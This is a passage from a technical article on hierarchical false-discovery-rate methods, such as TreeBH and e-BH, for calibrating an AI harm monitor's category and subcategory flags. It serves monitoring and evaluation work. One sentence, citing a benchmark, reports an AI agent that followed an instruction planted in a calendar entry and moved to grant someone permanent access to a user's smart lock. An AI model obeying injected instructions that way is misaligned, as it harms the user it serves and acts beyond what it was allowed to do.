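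With a single level, this is the ordinary FDP. With more levels, a mistake counts more on a branch with few flags. The wrongly flagged explosives output adds 1/2 to the total, and the wrongly flagged threats output adds 1/16. Bogomolov and colleagues defend the uneven weights by arguing that a family reached through many flags was selected less strictly. They also allow equal weights, which would give 5/12, or 42%, in this example.

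The selective figure is sometimes lower than the pooled one. In a four-level tree that Bogomolov and colleagues work through, the pooled FDP at the finest level is 3/7, or 43%, while the selective figure is 17/48, or 35%.

They also built an example to show how far the two rates can diverge. It has six broad hypotheses with six narrower ones under each. In every group of six, five have two leaves each and the sixth has 90, making 600 leaves. One of the 90-leaf families consists entirely of real effects, and four others contain none. A pooled rate counts a wrong flag in one of those four families together with dozens of correct flags elsewhere, whereas the selective rate uses that family's own FDP, which a single wrong flag raises to 100%.

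Bogomolov and colleagues simulated this tree 1,000 times at each of several signal strengths, with independent p-values and a target of 10%. BH, applied to all 600 leaves together, controlled the pooled rate for leaves but not the selective rate for leaves or any of the rates at the two broader levels. It failed at the broadest level even though only one of the six null hypotheses there was true, so at most one rejection could be false. TreeBH controlled the rates it targets.

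The selective rate averages over the flagged categories, which keeps a large category from outweighing a small one, but many good categories can still hide a bad one. If the monitor flags 20 categories and makes no mistakes in 19 of them, but 80% of its weapons flags are wrong, the average is only 4%.

A separate FDR limit for each category does not limit the average error rate among the categories that end up with flags. Suppose 100 categories contain no harm at all and BH tests each one at 10%. On average, up to ten of them will have flags, and every one of those flags will be wrong. The separate limits still hold because the 90 or so categories without flags count as zeros. The selective rate averages only over the categories the procedure chose to test, so untested clean categories cannot lower it.

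### Which rate suits which user?

Which mistakes to count depends on how flagged outputs reach reviewers. Someone who reads a single mixed queue loses the same time to a wrong harassment flag as to a wrong weapons flag, so the level-restricted rate for outputs suits this reviewer well. In the two-category example, that reviewer would waste six of 105 readings, while a weapons specialist would waste four of five. If the specialist always covers weapons, the monitor can be given a separate FDR limit for that family in advance. If managers call in specialists only after the monitor flags their category, the selective rate fits better because it accounts for that selection.

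A safety team may use broad flags to decide which harms to work on and narrow ones to find examples for retraining. Multilayer control suits a team that reports the total number of false categories and false outputs. The selective rate is better for a team that assigns each category to different people, because it gives weight to errors in small categories. Under either method, the team should still check each category separately, because a single number doesn't show which categories contain the mistakes.

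Regulators also have to consider that the company being measured may have designed the tree. Merging harassment and weapons into one category would cut the selective figure in the example from 41% to 5.7% without changing any flags. A regulator comparing companies would do better with a level-restricted rate on a fixed list of harms, published alongside the figures for each harm. If one false finding could lead to a fine or a ban, a family-wise limit is safer than any of the FDRs.

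## How do the procedures test down a tree?

TreeBH, which Bogomolov and colleagues designed to control the selective FDR, passes over the tree twice. It first works up the tree, giving every broad category a p-value based on the p-values beneath it. It then works down, applying BH to one family at a time and skipping any family whose parent it did not flag.

### TreeBH step by step

The upward pass starts with a valid p-value for every leaf. It combines the p-values in each family into one for the parent, using a rule that Simes introduced in 1986. If the family has k members and p(j) is the j-th smallest of their p-values, then

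p(parent) = the smallest value of p(j) × k/j, for j from 1 to k.

If a category's three subcategories have p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.60, the rule computes 0.001 × 3/1 = 0.003, 0.02 × 3/2 = 0.03 and 0.60 × 3/3 = 0.60. It then assigns the category the smallest result, 0.003. In a deeper tree, TreeBH combines these new p-values in the same way at each level up to the top.

The downward pass has three steps:

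1. Apply BH at level q to the top family. If it flags nothing, stop.
2. Under each flagged node, apply BH to the children at a reduced level. The reduced level is q multiplied by the share of nodes flagged in the parent's family, and by the same share for the family of each ancestor above it.
3. Continue until there are no flagged nodes left with children to test.

For a family F, the level is therefore

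q(F) = q × Π (number flagged in G / size of G),

where the product runs over every family G that contains F's parent or a higher ancestor.

Suppose a monitor has tested a batch of outputs for four broad harms with three subcategories each, and q = 0.10.

| Category | Subcategory p-values | Simes value | BH limit | Category flagged? | Subcategories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.001, 0.02, 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.025 | Yes | 0.001 and 0.02 |
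| Self-harm | 0.015, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.045 | 0.050 | Yes | 0.015 |
| Hate | 0.04, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.075 | No | Not tested |
| Fraud | 0.25, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.100 | No | Not tested |

BH flags two of the four categories, violence and self-harm, so TreeBH tests their subcategories at 0.10 × 2/4 = 0.05. In a family of three subcategories, the BH limits at that level are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05. TreeBH flags two kinds of violence and one kind of self-harm.

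Flat BH, which applies BH to all twelve subcategories as a single list, flags the same three. The third-smallest p-value, 0.02, is within its limit of 0.025, and every larger p-value exceeds its own limit. Unlike TreeBH, flat BH does not control the FDR for the broad categories.

If the tree had another layer, TreeBH would test it at a different level in each branch. TreeBH flagged two of the three kinds of violence, so it would test their children at 0.10 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 0.033. It flagged only one of the three self-harm subcategories, so it would test that subcategory's children at 0.10 × 2/4 × 1/3 = 0.017.

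### Why the children face a stricter test

Testing the children of every flagged category at the full 10% would not hold the average error among those categories to 10%, because the monitor chose them for their small p-values. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011) gives an example with 100 families of two hypotheses each, where every null hypothesis is true. An investigator tests only the families containing a p-value below 0.05, which is about ten of them, and applies a Bonferroni correction at 5% within each. About five of the 100 families will contain a false finding, and all five are among the ten tested, so the error rate among the tested families is 51% instead of the intended 5%.

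In another example, each family had 100 hypotheses and the same rule selected 99% of the families. Because the rule excluded so few families, the error rate among the selected ones was 4.9%.

Benjamini and Bogomolov's remedy is to multiply the testing level by the share of families selected. Suppose there are m families and the monitor selects R of them. Each selected family has a weight of 1/R in the average FDP. Testing it at level qR/m keeps its expected FDP at or below qR/m, so it adds at most

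1/R × qR/m = q/m

to the average. R cancels out, and m families together can add no more than q. In the worked example, each category adds at most 1/2 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the four add at most 0.10.

In its simplest form, the argument requires p-values in different families to be independent. It also requires that a selected family's p-values do not affect how many other families are selected. BH meets this second condition because lowering the p-value of a node that is already flagged does not change the number of flags. TreeBH repeats the argument at each level, so it multiplies the shares together.

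BH follows the same logic, because its limit for k flags out of m is kα/m, which is α multiplied by the share flagged. Benjamini and Bogomolov show that applying their correction repeatedly to families of one hypothesis each reproduces BH exactly.

Benjamini and Bogomolov also show that no procedure can promise the same protection within each selected family for every possible selection rule.

### Why a flagged category always has a flagged child

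The Simes value of a family is also the lowest level at which BH would flag anything in that family, a property Barber and Ramdas use in building the p-filter. If TreeBH flags R of the m nodes in the top family, each flagged node has a Simes value of at most qR/m. TreeBH then tests the children of each flagged node at that same level, so BH must flag at least one of them. In the example, self-harm only just passes both tests. Its Simes value of 0.045 is under 0.05, and its smallest subcategory p-value, 0.015, is under 0.05/3.

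The same reasoning works at every lower level if all levels use the same q, so reviewers never receive a category flag without a narrower flag beneath it. Controlling the selective FDR at the leaves therefore also controls it at every level above. When a category flag is wrong, every flag beneath it is wrong too, so the mistake counts at least as heavily lower down.

If q is stricter at the lower level, TreeBH can flag a category without flagging any of its subcategories. With q = 0.10 for categories and 0.05 for subcategories, it would still flag self-harm, but it would test the subcategories at 0.05 × 2/4 = 0.025. The smallest p-value would then have to be at most 0.008, and it is 0.015.

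A parent can also be flagged without any of its children if its p-value does not come from the Simes rule. Suppose a separately trained hate classifier gives the batch a p-value of 0.01 for hate. BH would then flag three categories, including hate, and test their children at 0.075, but none of the hate subcategories would be flagged. The team would learn that the batch contains hate but not which kind. That may be more useful than missing the hate, and the extra category flag also makes the tests under violence and self-harm less strict.

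A separate classifier can also save computing time. The Simes rule requires every leaf's p-value before the downward pass, so the monitor must score every narrow harm, even those TreeBH never tests. If each broad category has its own classifier, the monitor can score only the narrow harms that TreeBH tests. Bogomolov and colleagues designed TreeBH to allow data to arrive in this order.

Their software also offers Fisher's method, which multiplies the children's p-values, so moderate evidence spread across several children can give the parent a small p-value. It assumes the children's p-values are independent. In the example, it would give p-values of 0.001 for violence, 0.074 for self-harm, 0.087 for hate and 0.60 for fraud, and BH would flag only violence. The Simes rule suits harms that usually appear in one specific form, since a single very small p-value is enough to flag the parent.

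### Other ways to divide the error allowance

Benjamini and Bogomolov's method has two levels and allows more ways to select the top-level categories than TreeBH does. A team could select the ten highest-scoring categories, or use almost any other rule, before testing inside them. It could also limit the family-wise error rate within each category if even one false flag would be a serious problem. *Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* uses BH on Simes values to select the families and BH again inside them, which is the same as TreeBH on a two-level tree.

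Yekutieli's 2008 procedure also applies BH family by family, but it tests every family at the same low level to control the full-tree FDR. *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (Lynch and Guo, 2016) gives an example in which that level is 0.0174 for a target of 0.05. At the same ratio, a target of 0.10 means testing at about 0.035. In the twelve-subcategory example, the procedure would then flag violence and two of its subcategories but miss self-harm, whose p-value of 0.045 exceeds the second-rank limit of 0.017. Yekutieli's guarantee also requires independent p-values, but a Simes value depends on the p-values used to compute it.

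Lynch and Guo test the tree one depth at a time. They pool all the nodes at a given depth whose parents were flagged, whichever branch they are on, and give each node its own threshold:

threshold for node i = α × (ℓ(i)/ℓ) × (m(i) + r − 1)/m(i).

Here ℓ is the number of leaves in the tree, ℓ(i) is the number of those leaves under node i, m(i) is the number of nodes in node i's subtree, including i, and r is the total number of flags so far, including those at the current depth. As in BH, the procedure chooses the largest number of flags for which that many nodes meet their thresholds.

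For a leaf, the threshold simplifies to αr/ℓ, which is the flat BH limit except that r includes the flags on broad categories. Each broad flag therefore loosens the threshold for the tests below it. This is valid because Lynch and Guo's procedure controls the full-tree FDR, which counts broad flags as discoveries.

Their worked example has one node at the top, two below it and four leaves, with a target of 0.05. The top node has a p-value of 0.01. One of its children has a p-value of 0.008, and that child's two leaves have p-values of 0.03 and 0.05. The other three p-values are 0.6 or higher. Lynch and Guo's procedure flags the top node, the child at 0.008 and both of its leaves, because the leaf threshold rises to 0.05 once four nodes are flagged. Yekutieli's procedure flags only the top node and the child. TreeBH would also flag only those two, since it would test the leaves at 0.025.

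Lynch and Guo's method sets a much stricter p-value threshold than TreeBH for broad nodes with many descendants, but a looser one for leaves. Consider a million outputs, each at the top of its own tree with 20 categories and 100 subcategories below, and suppose the monitor flags 1,000 outputs at q = 0.10. The output-level threshold is 0.0001 under TreeBH and about 0.0000009 under Lynch and Guo's formula, which is over a hundred times stricter. If each flagged output has one flagged category and one flagged subcategory, the leaf threshold is 0.000001 under TreeBH and 0.000003 under Lynch and Guo's method.

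Lynch and Guo also offer a more powerful version, which requires positive dependence and assumes that p-values at different depths are independent of each other. It would flag the same two categories and three subcategories as TreeBH in the twelve-subcategory example. However, Simes values break the independence assumption, so a designer who wanted the guarantee would need separate evidence for each level.

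### Several parents, several layers and the most specific flags

TreeBH cannot handle a harm such as threatening hate, which belongs under both hate and violence. *DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) extends Lynch and Guo's basic procedure to graphs in which a node can have several parents. DAGGER divides a shared node's weight equally among its parents. Threatening hate would count as half a leaf under hate and half under violence, so it would not inflate the size of the tree. On an ordinary tree, DAGGER is identical to the basic procedure, and if no node has a parent, it is identical to BH.

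DAGGER tests a node with more than one parent only after flagging all of its parents. For example, if "hateful threat" is a category under both hate and violence, DAGGER would not flag a hateful threat as one when the evidence for hate was strong but the evidence for violence fell just short.

The p-filter avoids the top-down order altogether. It gives each layer one threshold, starting at that layer's target FDR. It then lowers the threshold until

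number of groups in the layer × threshold / number of groups still flagged

is no greater than the target. Lowering one threshold can remove flags from other layers, so the procedure cycles through the layers until nothing changes. In the twelve-subcategory example, with a target of 10% for both layers, the thresholds settle at 0.025 for subcategories and 0.05 for categories. The p-filter flags the same nodes as TreeBH. It applies the same subcategory threshold in every category, though, and needs all the p-values at the start.

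Some teams want only the most specific flag on each branch. Katsevich and colleagues proposed Focused BH for this purpose. For each possible cut-off t, it flags every node with a p-value of at most t, removes flags that have a more specific flag beneath them, and counts those left. It chooses the largest t for which

total number of nodes × t / number of flags left

is at most α. The total includes the broad nodes, but the flags left usually do not. In the example there are 16 nodes, so keeping three subcategory flags at t = 0.02 gives 16 × 0.02/3 = 0.107, just over the target. Focused BH falls back to a single flag, the kind of violence with a p-value of 0.001.

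Gablenz and Sabatti approach the same problem with e-values, measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Their general procedure, eLP, uses optimisation to find the most valuable set of non-overlapping flags, where flags that cover fewer items are worth more. If there are N nodes and the set contains R flags, each flagged node must have an e-value of at least N/(αR). This requirement controls the FDR regardless of how the e-values depend on one another.

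KeLP is the version Gablenz and Sabatti built to find which variables are related to an outcome. It gets its e-values from "knockoffs", synthetic copies of the variables that have no connection to the outcome beyond what the real ones provide. A harm monitor that starts with p-values would need another source of e-values. It could convert the p-values, but this loses power. One standard conversion, 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of 0.001 into an e-value of about 16. With 16 nodes and α = 0.10, a single flag needs an e-value of 160, so eLP would flag nothing in the example. Averaging the children's e-values to get the parent's is also valid, but eLP would then never choose the parent over its children.

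In one simulation, Gablenz and Sabatti used 1,000 variables in correlated blocks of five. KeLP mostly flagged whole blocks when the effects were weak and single variables when they were strong. Its power, the share of real effects it found, came close to that of testing each level separately and keeping the most specific flags. That method has no FDR guarantee, and when a simple correction was added to restore the guarantee, it found no effects.

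*Controlling False Discovery in Arbitrarily Structured Hypothesis Spaces via Reproducing Kernels* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) proposes fitting a smooth function across the hypotheses instead of testing them in sequence down the tree. A kernel specifies how closely related the hypotheses are. The same algorithm works for trees, general graphs and continuous spaces, and Perets and Mannor prove that two decision rules based on it control the FDR.

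This table compares the main p-value procedures on the twelve subcategories at a target of 0.10.

| Procedure | Categories flagged | Subcategories flagged | Error rate it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeBH | Violence, self-harm | 3 | Selective FDR at each level |
| Yekutieli's procedure | Violence | 2 | Full-tree FDR |
| Lynch and Guo's basic procedure, DAGGER | Violence | 2 | Full-tree FDR |
| p-filter | Violence, self-harm | 3 | FDR in each layer |
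| Focused BH | None kept | 1 | Outer-node FDR |
| Flat BH | Not tested | 3 | FDR for subcategories |

### When does a tree find more than flat BH?

In TreeBH, the threshold for a leaf is q multiplied by the share of hypotheses flagged in each family on its branch, including its own. In the example, this gives 0.10 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 0.033 for violence and 0.10 × 2/4 × 1/3 = 0.017 for self-harm. The flat BH threshold is 0.10 × 3/12 = 0.025 for both. A tree therefore makes it easier than flat BH does to flag a harm whose siblings are also present, and harder to flag one that appears alone.

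Changing a single p-value can make either procedure flag more than the other. If the third kind of violence had a p-value of 0.045 instead of 0.60, TreeBH would flag four kinds of harm, all three kinds of violence and one of self-harm, while flat BH would still flag three. If instead the smallest self-harm p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.018, the Simes value for self-harm would become 0.054, and the category would narrowly fail. With only one category in four flagged, TreeBH would test the kinds of violence at level 0.025, and the one with a p-value of 0.02 would also fail, because the cutoff for the second-smallest of three p-values is about 0.017. TreeBH would then flag only one kind of harm, while flat BH would still flag the same three.

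If all families at a level are the same size and every tested family has the same number of flags, TreeBH and flat BH have the same leaf threshold. This matters for a monitor looking for rare harms. Take the million outputs with 20 categories and five subcategories in each, and suppose 1,000 outputs each contain one narrow harm. TreeBH's threshold for that harm is

0.10 × 1,000/1,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 0.000001,

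which is exactly what flat BH requires for 1,000 flags among 100 million tests. Skipping most of the narrow tests does not make those harms easier to find. It saves computation if the broad categories have their own classifiers, and those classifiers may detect harms that the narrow ones miss. But the narrow flags gain only if related harms appear together.

The TreeBH simulations on the 600-leaf tree, which has a few very large families, had this kind of clustering. Bogomolov and colleagues drew each test score from a normal distribution with mean zero for true nulls and a positive mean for real effects. TreeBH had higher power than flat BH, the p-filter and the two-level method at the two finer levels. Flat BH found substantially more only at the broadest level, where it did not control the FDR. TreeBH benefited from families in which nearly all the hypotheses were real effects or nearly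 all were null. Building the tree in two steps also helped, because each top-level Simes value combined six p-values instead of 100.

The advantage was smaller in a second simulation, with 10,000 hypotheses in a 100 × 100 grid and a target of 20%. Of the 465 real effects, 450 formed two square blocks and 15 lay alone along a diagonal. Given the same hierarchy, the p-filter controlled every error rate that Bogomolov and colleagues measured but found fewer effects than TreeBH at the finest level, though many of the differences were small. In a third simulation, modelled on genetic data, only 50 of 8,713 variants had an effect. TreeBH and the two-level method had similar power, and the p-filter had not finished after 24 hours.

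Barber and Ramdas also found little difference in power in a simpler grouped design. They used 100 groups of ten hypotheses and placed 55 real effects in ten of the groups. Flat BH found slightly more of these effects than the p-filter or the two-level method, but it failed to control the FDR for groups.

Strong evidence at the top can help a procedure find more effects, even when the finer effects are weak. Ramdas and colleagues simulated 100 broad nodes and 100 narrow ones, each narrow node having two parents. The real effects had a mean score of 5 at the top and 1 at the bottom. DAGGER found more of them than BH run on all 200 nodes together. The difference between levels was less extreme in their simulations on a graph of 4,952 gene categories. There, BH had the highest power because it could flag a node without first flagging its parents.

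Lynch and Guo's simulations compared hierarchical procedures with one another, not with flat BH. Both of their trees had 1,000 leaves. The shallow tree had ten parents with 100 children each, and the deep tree had four levels, with eight nodes at the top and five children per parent. Real effects were stronger near the top, where the mean score was 3 or 3.5, than at the leaves, where it was 2. Lynch and Guo varied the share of true null leaves from 20% to 100% and ran each setting 5,000 times at a target false discovery rate of 5%.

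Their basic procedure did better than Yekutieli's on the shallow tree but worse on the deep one. The version that assumes independence between depths did best on both, and in some settings found twice as many real effects as Yekutieli's. It also kept the FDR below 5% when every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.25 or 0.75, which violates that assumption. This is encouraging, but those simulations gave each broad node its own score and did not use the Simes rule.

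The choice of assumptions made an even larger difference on real data. Lynch and Guo tested whether 1,631 microbes and the groups containing them were more abundant in some environments than others, a total of 3,261 hypotheses. At a target of 5%, their basic procedure rejected 118, Yekutieli's rejected 230, and the version assuming independence between depths rejected 1,156. But each group's abundance was the total for the microbes inside it, so the p-values at different depths came from the same counts. The 1,156 rejections therefore have no proven guarantee, and nobody knows how many are correct.

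Bogomolov and colleagues compared TreeBH with flat BH in a search for genetic variants that affect the activity of nearby genes in human tissues. TreeBH reported about 45,000 variants, compared with 86,000 for flat BH. But for each variant-gene pair it reported, TreeBH found an effect in an average of 5.4 tissues, compared with 3.5 for flat BH. Variants often affect the same gene in several tissues, so the real effects were probably clustered, which favours a tree.

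In Bogomolov and colleagues' study of gut bacteria and colorectal cancer, flat BH flagged 33 of 496 bacterial groups at a target of 5%, while TreeBH flagged 19 using an eight-level tree. TreeBH found four species that flat BH missed, including two from the genus the original researchers had linked to the disease. But it missed eleven species that flat BH flagged, ten of them in "unknown" categories that Bogomolov's team had created for bacteria with incomplete classifications. Members of such a category may have little in common, so a real effect in one gets little support from the others. A harm monitor could lose flags in the same way if it placed unusual outputs in a catch-all category.

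## Do the guarantees hold when harm labels depend on one another?

The guarantees for BH and TreeBH have been proved only for certain kinds of dependence among p-values. Harm scores are rarely independent, so a designer needs to know which kinds the proofs allow, and how many fewer flags a monitor will raise if it uses a method that allows any kind.

### Where the dependence comes from

Harms often occur together. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets. Three language models labelled every conversation, and human annotators settled the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed. Of the 16,423 unsafe conversations, 5,776 (35%) belonged to more than one of the benchmark's 15 categories. In one such conversation, an AI agent followed an instruction planted in a calendar entry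 and moved to give another person permanent access to the user's smart lock. The conversation received the labels agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

A finer taxonomy would probably have more overlap, because Mo and colleagues merged categories that often occur together, such as hate speech and discrimination. But half of GuardZoo is unsafe by design, so the share could be quite different in live traffic.

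The scores also depend on one another because a single classifier usually produces all of them. A medical description of an injury might raise the scores for violence, gore and self-harm at once. Mo and colleagues' own system, RouteGuard, divides the work among five specialised classifiers. But all five started from the same small model, and one router selects which of them process a conversation, so their mistakes could still coincide.

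Near-duplicate outputs also create dependence. A model may give thousands of users almost the same answer, and a classifier will give all those answers almost the same score.

Some classifiers turn their scores into probabilities that sum to one across the categories. A higher probability for threats then leaves less for the other categories, which can push p-values in opposite directions. If "safe" is one of the categories, the harm scores can still rise together as the "safe" score falls, so the direction of the dependence is hard to predict. Training the classifier to give a separate yes-or-no score for each harm removes this constraint.

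### Dependent labels and dependent p-values

The proofs treat the true labels as fixed and only the p-values as random. Suppose every output that contains a threat also contains hate speech. BH still controls the FDR if the errors in the two scores are independent. TreeBH can even find more harms when related ones appear together.

The danger is dependence among the p-values of true nulls, the harms that are absent from an output. For example, a harmless news report that quotes a slur may get low p-values for both hate and harassment. GuardZoo's co-occurrence figures do not show how often this happens, because they count harms that are present. A developer would have to measure it on outputs known to be free of those harms.

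Co-occurring labels can still make a p-value invalid. Suppose 1% of all gore-free outputs score above some threshold for gore, but 20% of those that contain a threat do. A threatening output at that threshold gets a p-value of 0.01 for gore when it should get 0.20. With output trees, TreeBH would run into this problem often, because it tests for gore only in outputs it has already flagged as violent. The designer would need to calibrate the gore test on outputs that are violent but contain no gore.

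### What positive dependence means

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH controls the FDR under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). The definition of PRDS uses "increasing" sets. A set D of possible p-value lists is increasing if raising any p-value in a list in D always gives another list in D. For example, the lists for which BH flags at most three outputs form an increasing set, because raising a p-value never adds flags.

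The p-values are PRDS on the true nulls if, for every increasing set D and every true null i,

P(the list of p-values is in D | p(i) = x)

never falls as x rises. Roughly, a low p-value for an absent harm must not make the other p-values tend to be higher. Independent p-values satisfy this condition. So do one-sided p-values from jointly normal scores when no two scores are negatively correlated, which is a reasonable first model of a classifier that sometimes scores everything too high.

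Under PRDS, BH controls the average FDP, but it does not limit the number of false flags in a single batch. Suppose a batch consists of 1,000 copies of one harmless output, all with the same p-value. BH at 10% flags all 1,000 if that p-value is at most 0.10, and none otherwise, so the FDR is 10%. With 1,000 unrelated harmless outputs, BH would also raise flags in 10% of batches, but usually only one or two per batch. Removing near-duplicates before testing would prevent the thousand-flag batches.

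BH can also control the false discovery rate when PRDS fails. For example, suppose two absent harms have p-values that always add up to one, so that one is low whenever the other is high. BH at 10% flags a harm only if its p-value is at most 0.05. One of the two p-values is that low in exactly 10% of runs, so the false discovery rate is 10%.

Other patterns do break the guarantee. Suppose the p-values of two absent harms behave like this:

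| Outcome | Probability | BH at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First at most 0.05, second above 0.10 | 5% | Flags the first |
| Second at most 0.05, first above 0.10 | 5% | Flags the second |
| Both between 0.05 and 0.10 | 5% | Flags both |
| Both above 0.10 | 85% | Flags nothing |

Each p-value is valid on its own, since it falls below 0.05 in 5% of runs and below 0.10 in 10%. Yet BH raises a false flag in 15% of runs. A real classifier is unlikely to behave this way, but a guarantee that holds under every form of dependence has to cover it.

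PRDS also restricts how the p-values of absent harms relate to those of harms that are present. Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025), in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control*, discuss a weaker condition called PRDN, which concerns only the p-values of true nulls, here the absent harms. Weijie Su proved in 2018 that under PRDN, BH at level q keeps the FDR at or below q − q ln q. For q = 0.10, this bound is 33%. To guarantee an FDR of at most 10%, a monitor would have to run BH at about 2%. Su's result covers BH on a single list, not TreeBH.

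### What TreeBH's theorems require

Bogomolov and colleagues prove four theorems about TreeBH and its variants.

| Theorem | Conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid p-values at every node; positive dependence within each family, and between its true nulls and its ancestors' siblings | sFDR within its target at each level |
| 2 | Valid p-values at every node; each family independent of its ancestors' siblings; a suitable test within each family | The same for other error rates, such as the family-wise rate |
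| 3 | Each parent null is the intersection of its children's; all the leaf p-values together are PRDS; parents' p-values come from their children's | sFDR at the leaves, and at every level with the Simes rule and equal targets |
| 4 | Valid p-values at every node, with any dependence | sFDR at each level, using a stricter version of TreeBH |

In the example with twelve subcategories, the first theorem requires positive dependence between the p-values for the kinds of violence and the p-values for self-harm, hate and fraud. It places no condition on how the p-value for violence relates to those of its own subcategories, so a broad classifier and a narrow one on the same branch can share data or even errors. Lynch and Guo use a condition slightly weaker than PRDS, but their assumption is more demanding in this respect because it applies to all the p-values in the tree, including those of parents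 and their own children.

A team that wants a different error measure within some families needs the second theorem. For example, it might want to limit the chance of even one false flag among the kinds of child exploitation. The theorem would then require the p-values for those kinds to be independent of the p-values for the other broad categories, which is hard to defend when one classifier scores everything.

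The third theorem applies to a monitor that scores only the narrow harms and combines their p-values with the Simes rule. The designer must check one dependence condition, on the leaves, but doesn't need to show separately that each parent's p-value is valid. The theorem also requires the strict rule linking parents to children, which would fail if an output contained a kind of violence not listed among the narrow harms.

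To see why dependence matters, consider one absent harm at the bottom of the tree. Let N be the product of the family sizes along its branch, which is 4 × 3 = 12 in the example. Let s be the product of the numbers flagged in those families. TreeBH flags the harm only if its p-value is at most qs/N, and the mistake then adds 1/s to the selective FDP. If s were fixed, it would cancel out, as in the earlier argument for TreeBH's testing levels. The expected addition would be at most q/N, and twelve such harms would add at most q. But s varies with the other p-values. Under positive dependence, a low p-value tends to come with more flags elsewhere, which makes s larger and the mistake less costly. In the worst case, s is always just large enough for the harm to be flagged, and the expected addition becomes

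q/N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

For N = 12 the sum in brackets is 3.10, so the ordinary version of TreeBH cannot have a selective FDR above 31% on this tree, however the leaf p-values depend on one another. The sum grows slowly, but for a tree with 100 million leaves it is about 19, which makes the bound 190% and therefore useless.

Bogomolov and colleagues included dependent p-values in one of their three simulations, with somewhat reassuring results. They used real genetic data from 5,402 people to simulate the activity of 250 genes in five tissues, with errors correlated across tissues. Across 25 simulated datasets with a target of 5%, TreeBH kept its error rates at least approximately within the target, but flat BH did not. Twenty-five datasets are too few to rule out a small excess, and the simulation did not include scores that must sum to one. Bogomolov and colleagues believe that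 many applications do not need the stricter version. That seems plausible for a monitor with separate yes-or-no scores, but genetic data are weak evidence about harm classifiers.

A developer can test the guarantee directly by running TreeBH on batches of outputs known to contain none of the listed harms. At q = 0.10, it should raise flags in at most one such batch in ten. A higher rate would show that the p-values are invalid or that their dependence is breaking the guarantee. This test doesn't cover how the procedure behaves when some harms are present.

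### The correction for arbitrary dependence

The stricter version of TreeBH divides each testing level by the sum from the worst-case calculation. Write

g(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The top family gets level q/g(n), where n is its size. Every lower family gets its usual TreeBH level divided by g(N), where N is the product of the family sizes along its branch, including its own. With only one family, this is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which controls the FDR under any dependence.

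The parents' p-values need a correction too, because the Simes rule can give an invalid p-value under arbitrary dependence. One option is the Bonferroni rule, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a family by the size of the family.

In the twelve-subcategory example, the top family has four members and g(4) = 2.08, so its testing level falls from 0.10 to 0.048.

| Category | Smallest p-value × 3 | BH limit | Flagged? |
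|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.003 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Self-harm | 0.045 | 0.024 | No |
| Hate | 0.12 | 0.036 | No |
| Fraud | 0.75 | 0.048 | No |

Violence is the only category that passes. With one of four categories flagged, the usual level for its subcategories would be 0.025. Dividing by g(12) = 3.10 gives 0.0081, and the BH limits for three subcategories are 0.0027, 0.0054 and 0.0081. The p-value of 0.001 passes, but those of 0.02 and 0.60 do not, which leaves one of the original three flags.

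Bogomolov and colleagues also allow a corrected Simes rule, which multiplies the Simes value by g(k) for a family of size k. It tends to do better than Bonferroni when a large share of the family's harms are present. Here it raises the value for violence to 0.0055, but the flags stay the same.

The loss is greater on a large tree. In the earlier example of 1,000 narrow harms among 100 million tests, the correction lowers TreeBH's threshold from 0.000001 to about 0.00000005, even if the monitor still flags all 1,000 outputs at the higher levels.

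### E-values and e-BH

A monitor can also avoid assumptions about dependence by using e-values, as eLP does. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. It can be read as the payout on a one-unit bet that the harm is present. If the harm is absent, the bettor cannot expect to profit, so a large payout is evidence of harm.

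For example, suppose 1% of gore-free outputs score above a certain threshold. A statistic that equals 100 above the threshold and 0 below it is an e-value, because its expected value for a gore-free output is 0.01 × 100 = 1. For any e-value, the chance of reaching 1/α if the null is true is at most α. A single test at the 10% level therefore rejects the null when the e-value is at least 10.

E-values are easy to combine because their average is also an e-value, however they depend on one another. This follows from the fact that the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Averaging p-values does not generally give a valid p-value.

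Wang and Ramdas introduced the e-BH procedure in 2022. Sort the m e-values from largest to smallest and write e(k) for the k-th largest. Find the largest k for which

e(k) ≥ m/(αk),

and flag the hypotheses with the k largest e-values. If no k satisfies the condition, flag nothing. This is BH with 1/e in place of each p-value, but it controls the FDR under any dependence.

If e-BH flags k hypotheses, each flagged hypothesis has an e-value of at least m/(αk), so 1/k is at most α/m times that e-value. Each wrong flag adds 1/k to the FDP, so the FDP is at most α/m times the sum of the e-values of all the true nulls. There are at most m true nulls, and each has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected FDP is at most α.

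### E-BH on a tree

The same reasoning works on a tree if we replace BH with e-BH in each family and keep TreeBH's testing levels. Suppose e-BH flags r of the n hypotheses in a family. Let R be the product of the numbers of hypotheses flagged in the families above it on its branch, and let M be the product of those families' sizes. The family's testing level is qR/M.

1. E-BH flags a hypothesis only if its e-value, e, is at least n divided by r times the testing level. That is nM/(rqR).
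2. If the flag is wrong, it adds 1/(Rr) to the selective FDP. The family has weight 1/R, and the flag is one of r.
3. Rearranging the first step shows that 1/(Rr) is at most qe/(nM). The numbers of flags have cancelled out, leaving only the e-value and the family sizes.
4. The selective FDP at this level of the tree is therefore at most the sum of qe/(nM) over its true nulls. Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the selective FDR is at most the sum of q/(nM).
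5. Across a whole level, the fractions 1/(nM) add up to at most 1. In the twelve-subcategory tree, each is 1/12. The selective FDR is therefore at most q.

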